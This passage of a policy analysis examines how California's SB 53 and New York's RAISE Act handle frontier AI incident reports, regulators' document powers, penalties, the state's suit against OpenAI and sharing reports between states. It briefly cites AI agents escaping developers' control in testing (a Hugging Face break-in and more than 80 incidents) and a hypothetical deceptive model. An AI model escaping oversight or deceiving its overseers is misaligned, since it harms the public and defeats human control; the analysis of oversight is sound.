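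Even with a 72-hour deadline, the state might not have received a report before the two-and-a-half-day attack ended, but it could still have used the report to warn other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and a regulator with an early, detailed report could have asked every large developer to check its test environments.

### What is public about reports to Cal OES?

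There is no public record that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to Cal OES. OpenAI was not required to report it under the state's interpretation of the law. It could have filed a report voluntarily, and people at Hugging Face could have reported the break-in through the channel for members of the public.

As of early December 2026, Cal OES does not appear to have published how many incident reports it has received since January, who sent them or what it did with them.

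The first annual report from Cal OES should include some information about incidents, but the agency must anonymize it and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will struggle to describe them without identifying the company, and may publish little more than a count.

Even a count of incidents would be useful. According to the complaint that Xinhua describes, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If Cal OES reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, either the definition excludes almost everything that worried investigators or companies aren't reporting what they should. Cal OES could help readers tell which by also counting the reports it judged to fall below the threshold.

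For now, most public information comes from the companies themselves. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted this sort of dependence in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), writing that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Hugging Face case supports that criticism, since the investigation followed a public announcement by the company being investigated.

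### Who can demand documents?

Neither Cal OES nor DIGIT has express power to demand documents or inspect a developer's premises. New York requires each large developer to name three contacts responsible for "receiving inquiries", but it does not expressly require them to answer those inquiries.

Earlier proposals would have given officials more access. Like SB 1047, New York's June 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety protocols, and it would have given the state's emergency division the same access, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final RAISE Act requires developers to keep the redacted information for five years but gives no official an express right to see it.

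Officials therefore have to use powers from other laws, and the attorneys general have the clearest ones. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced its investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) also reported the subpoena. According to the complaint, filed less than seven weeks after the subpoena, OpenAI acknowledged 80-odd incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. This is the clearest example so far of what investigators can learn beyond a company's own announcements.

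New York's Attorney General can also issue subpoenas under Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows investigations of repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business.

Cal OES may have its own subpoena power, which it has not used. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department subpoena records on matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the director of Cal OES could argue that incident reports are such a matter. A developer could reply that Cal OES, which is part of the governor's office, is not a "department" in that sense, or that legislators meant it only to review what companies send. The director's argument would be worth testing if a company refused to explain a serious report.

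DFS has a similar problem. Section 404 of New York's Financial Services Law lets the superintendent investigate suspected fraud or misconduct under the banking and insurance laws, and under other laws that give the superintendent investigative or enforcement powers. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, but that alone doesn't exclude it from section 404, which could still apply if the Act gives DFS something to enforce.

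DIGIT can hold a hearing and fine a developer that files false registration information, so DFS has a good argument that it can subpoena related records, such as ownership records. Its argument is weaker for incident reports and safety frameworks, because the Act gives the Attorney General the power to sue over those duties. DFS could argue that it can't properly review an incident without the underlying facts, but a developer would have a reasonable counterargument, and no court appears to have decided the question.

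DIGIT could avoid part of this dispute by using its rulemaking power to require follow-up information after every incident. A developer that then sent nothing would probably break the Act, and the Attorney General could sue. A right to ask for information is still weaker than a right to inspect, because the developer chooses which logs to send.

### What the state can punish

Suffering an incident is not itself a violation of either enacted law. Under the RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek penalties when a large frontier developer does any of these things:

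- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the Act
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its own framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its framework

SB 53 penalizes much the same violations as New York's law. A developer that followed a weak framework and reported promptly would owe no penalty under either law, however bad the incident. But an event too small to report could still expose a violation. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor dangerous tests continuously, then ran one with nobody watching, the Attorney General could sue even if the test hurt no one.

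DIGIT can fine developers $1,000 a day, but only over registration, so it can't penalize one that hides a critical safety incident. For that, the Attorney General has to find out about the concealment, sue and win. DIGIT will often be the first to suspect a problem, for example when a report contradicts an earlier internal-use risk summary, so it needs to refer such cases to the Attorney General quickly.

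Neither law's penalty section provides for court orders to change dangerous practices. SB 1047, which was not enacted, provided for court orders, damages and punitive damages. But both enacted laws leave other legal duties in place, and state lawyers can seek court orders under those duties.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53, and the published accounts give no sign that the case rests on it.

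SB 53 could still play a minor role, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on the violation of another statute. Bonta would need a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a broken commitment from OpenAI's framework. Failure to report the break-in would be hard to prove as a violation, since the state has said the break-in fell below the threshold.

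*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" endangering the public. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

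The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, though much depends on what OpenAI promised. The gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents is awkward for the company, but not disclosing an incident isn't automatically misleading. It would be much worse for OpenAI if it had presented the 27 as a complete list.

On the nuisance claim, OpenAI can argue that the attack damaged one company rather than the public. Bonta alleges a wider danger to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly before, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from old homes. But that paint was already in people's houses, whereas most of the harm Bonta describes hasn't happened.

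The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. If the defendants had each misled a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

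The court orders could matter more than the money. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the practices he considers unlawful, give up any profits from them, and return money or property it obtained improperly. Older laws therefore offer him stronger remedies than SB 53 does. But judges will have to work out what safe testing requires from general ideas about unfairness and nuisance, whereas a frontier AI law could have set a rule in advance.

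### New York's enforcement unit

EconoTimes reported that New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced the ASSET Unit the day after Bonta sued and was still hiring for it at the time. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act, which was then about six weeks from taking effect.

The unit also handles digital scams, privacy threats and child chatbot protections that begin in June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). These will probably bring in far more complaints than frontier models. A parent who complains about a chatbot also has a clearer injury than the public has from a misleading safety framework, so James will need to reserve some staff time for the rarer frontier model cases.

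ASSET relies partly on DIGIT for incident reports, which DIGIT must consider sending but can decide to withhold. James can also hear directly from AI workers. In September she urged them to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. New York's general whistleblower law should protect many people who report a substantial danger to public safety, but it may not cover an engineer who works in California.

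A worker's complaint could show that DIGIT's file is incomplete. The simplest safeguard would be for DIGIT to send ASSET every incident report as soon as it arrives. The Act already permits this, and it would take almost no work because few reports are likely.

### Sharing reports between states

In the March example, DIGIT learns about the deceptive model up to 12 days before Cal OES does, and the RAISE Act lets DIGIT tell California immediately.

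Narayan argues that New York could share reports through an existing platform for financial regulators without new legislation. DFS is well placed to do this because state financial regulators already use shared systems, such as the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which holds licensing records for mortgage lenders and other companies. Adapting an existing system would be quicker than asking several states to build one, but emergency agencies in California and Illinois would need access to a platform designed for financial regulators.

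Developers sometimes run their in-house models with fewer safeguards, Narayan notes, and a state with no frontier AI law has little chance of learning about these models. If New York warned the state, its attorney general might be able to use consumer-protection powers.

Under the two laws, New York could send California both incident reports and internal-use risk summaries but receive neither in return. SB 53 lets California officials send incident reports and employees' reports to "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own, so the law may not allow them to send these reports to DIGIT. The clause doesn't cover the risk summaries. California's legislators could allow both to be shared by adding a few words to the clause.

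Reports that DIGIT shares with other states may also lose their confidentiality. New York exempts these reports from its own public-records law, but it can't change the law of the state that receives them. California's exemption covers reports that developers submit to Cal OES under SB 53. A copy from DIGIT may not qualify, in which case Cal OES would have to rely on a more general exemption. DIGIT should get a written answer from each state on whether its law protects the reports before sending any.

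Each additional recipient is also another place from which reports could be stolen. The RAISE Act requires DIGIT to take reasonable precautions to limit access to internal-use reports, and it would be hard to do that while opening them to officials in 50 states. DIGIT could begin by sending incident reports to California and Illinois, which have staff assigned to read them, and giving other states a short warning when an incident threatens their residents.
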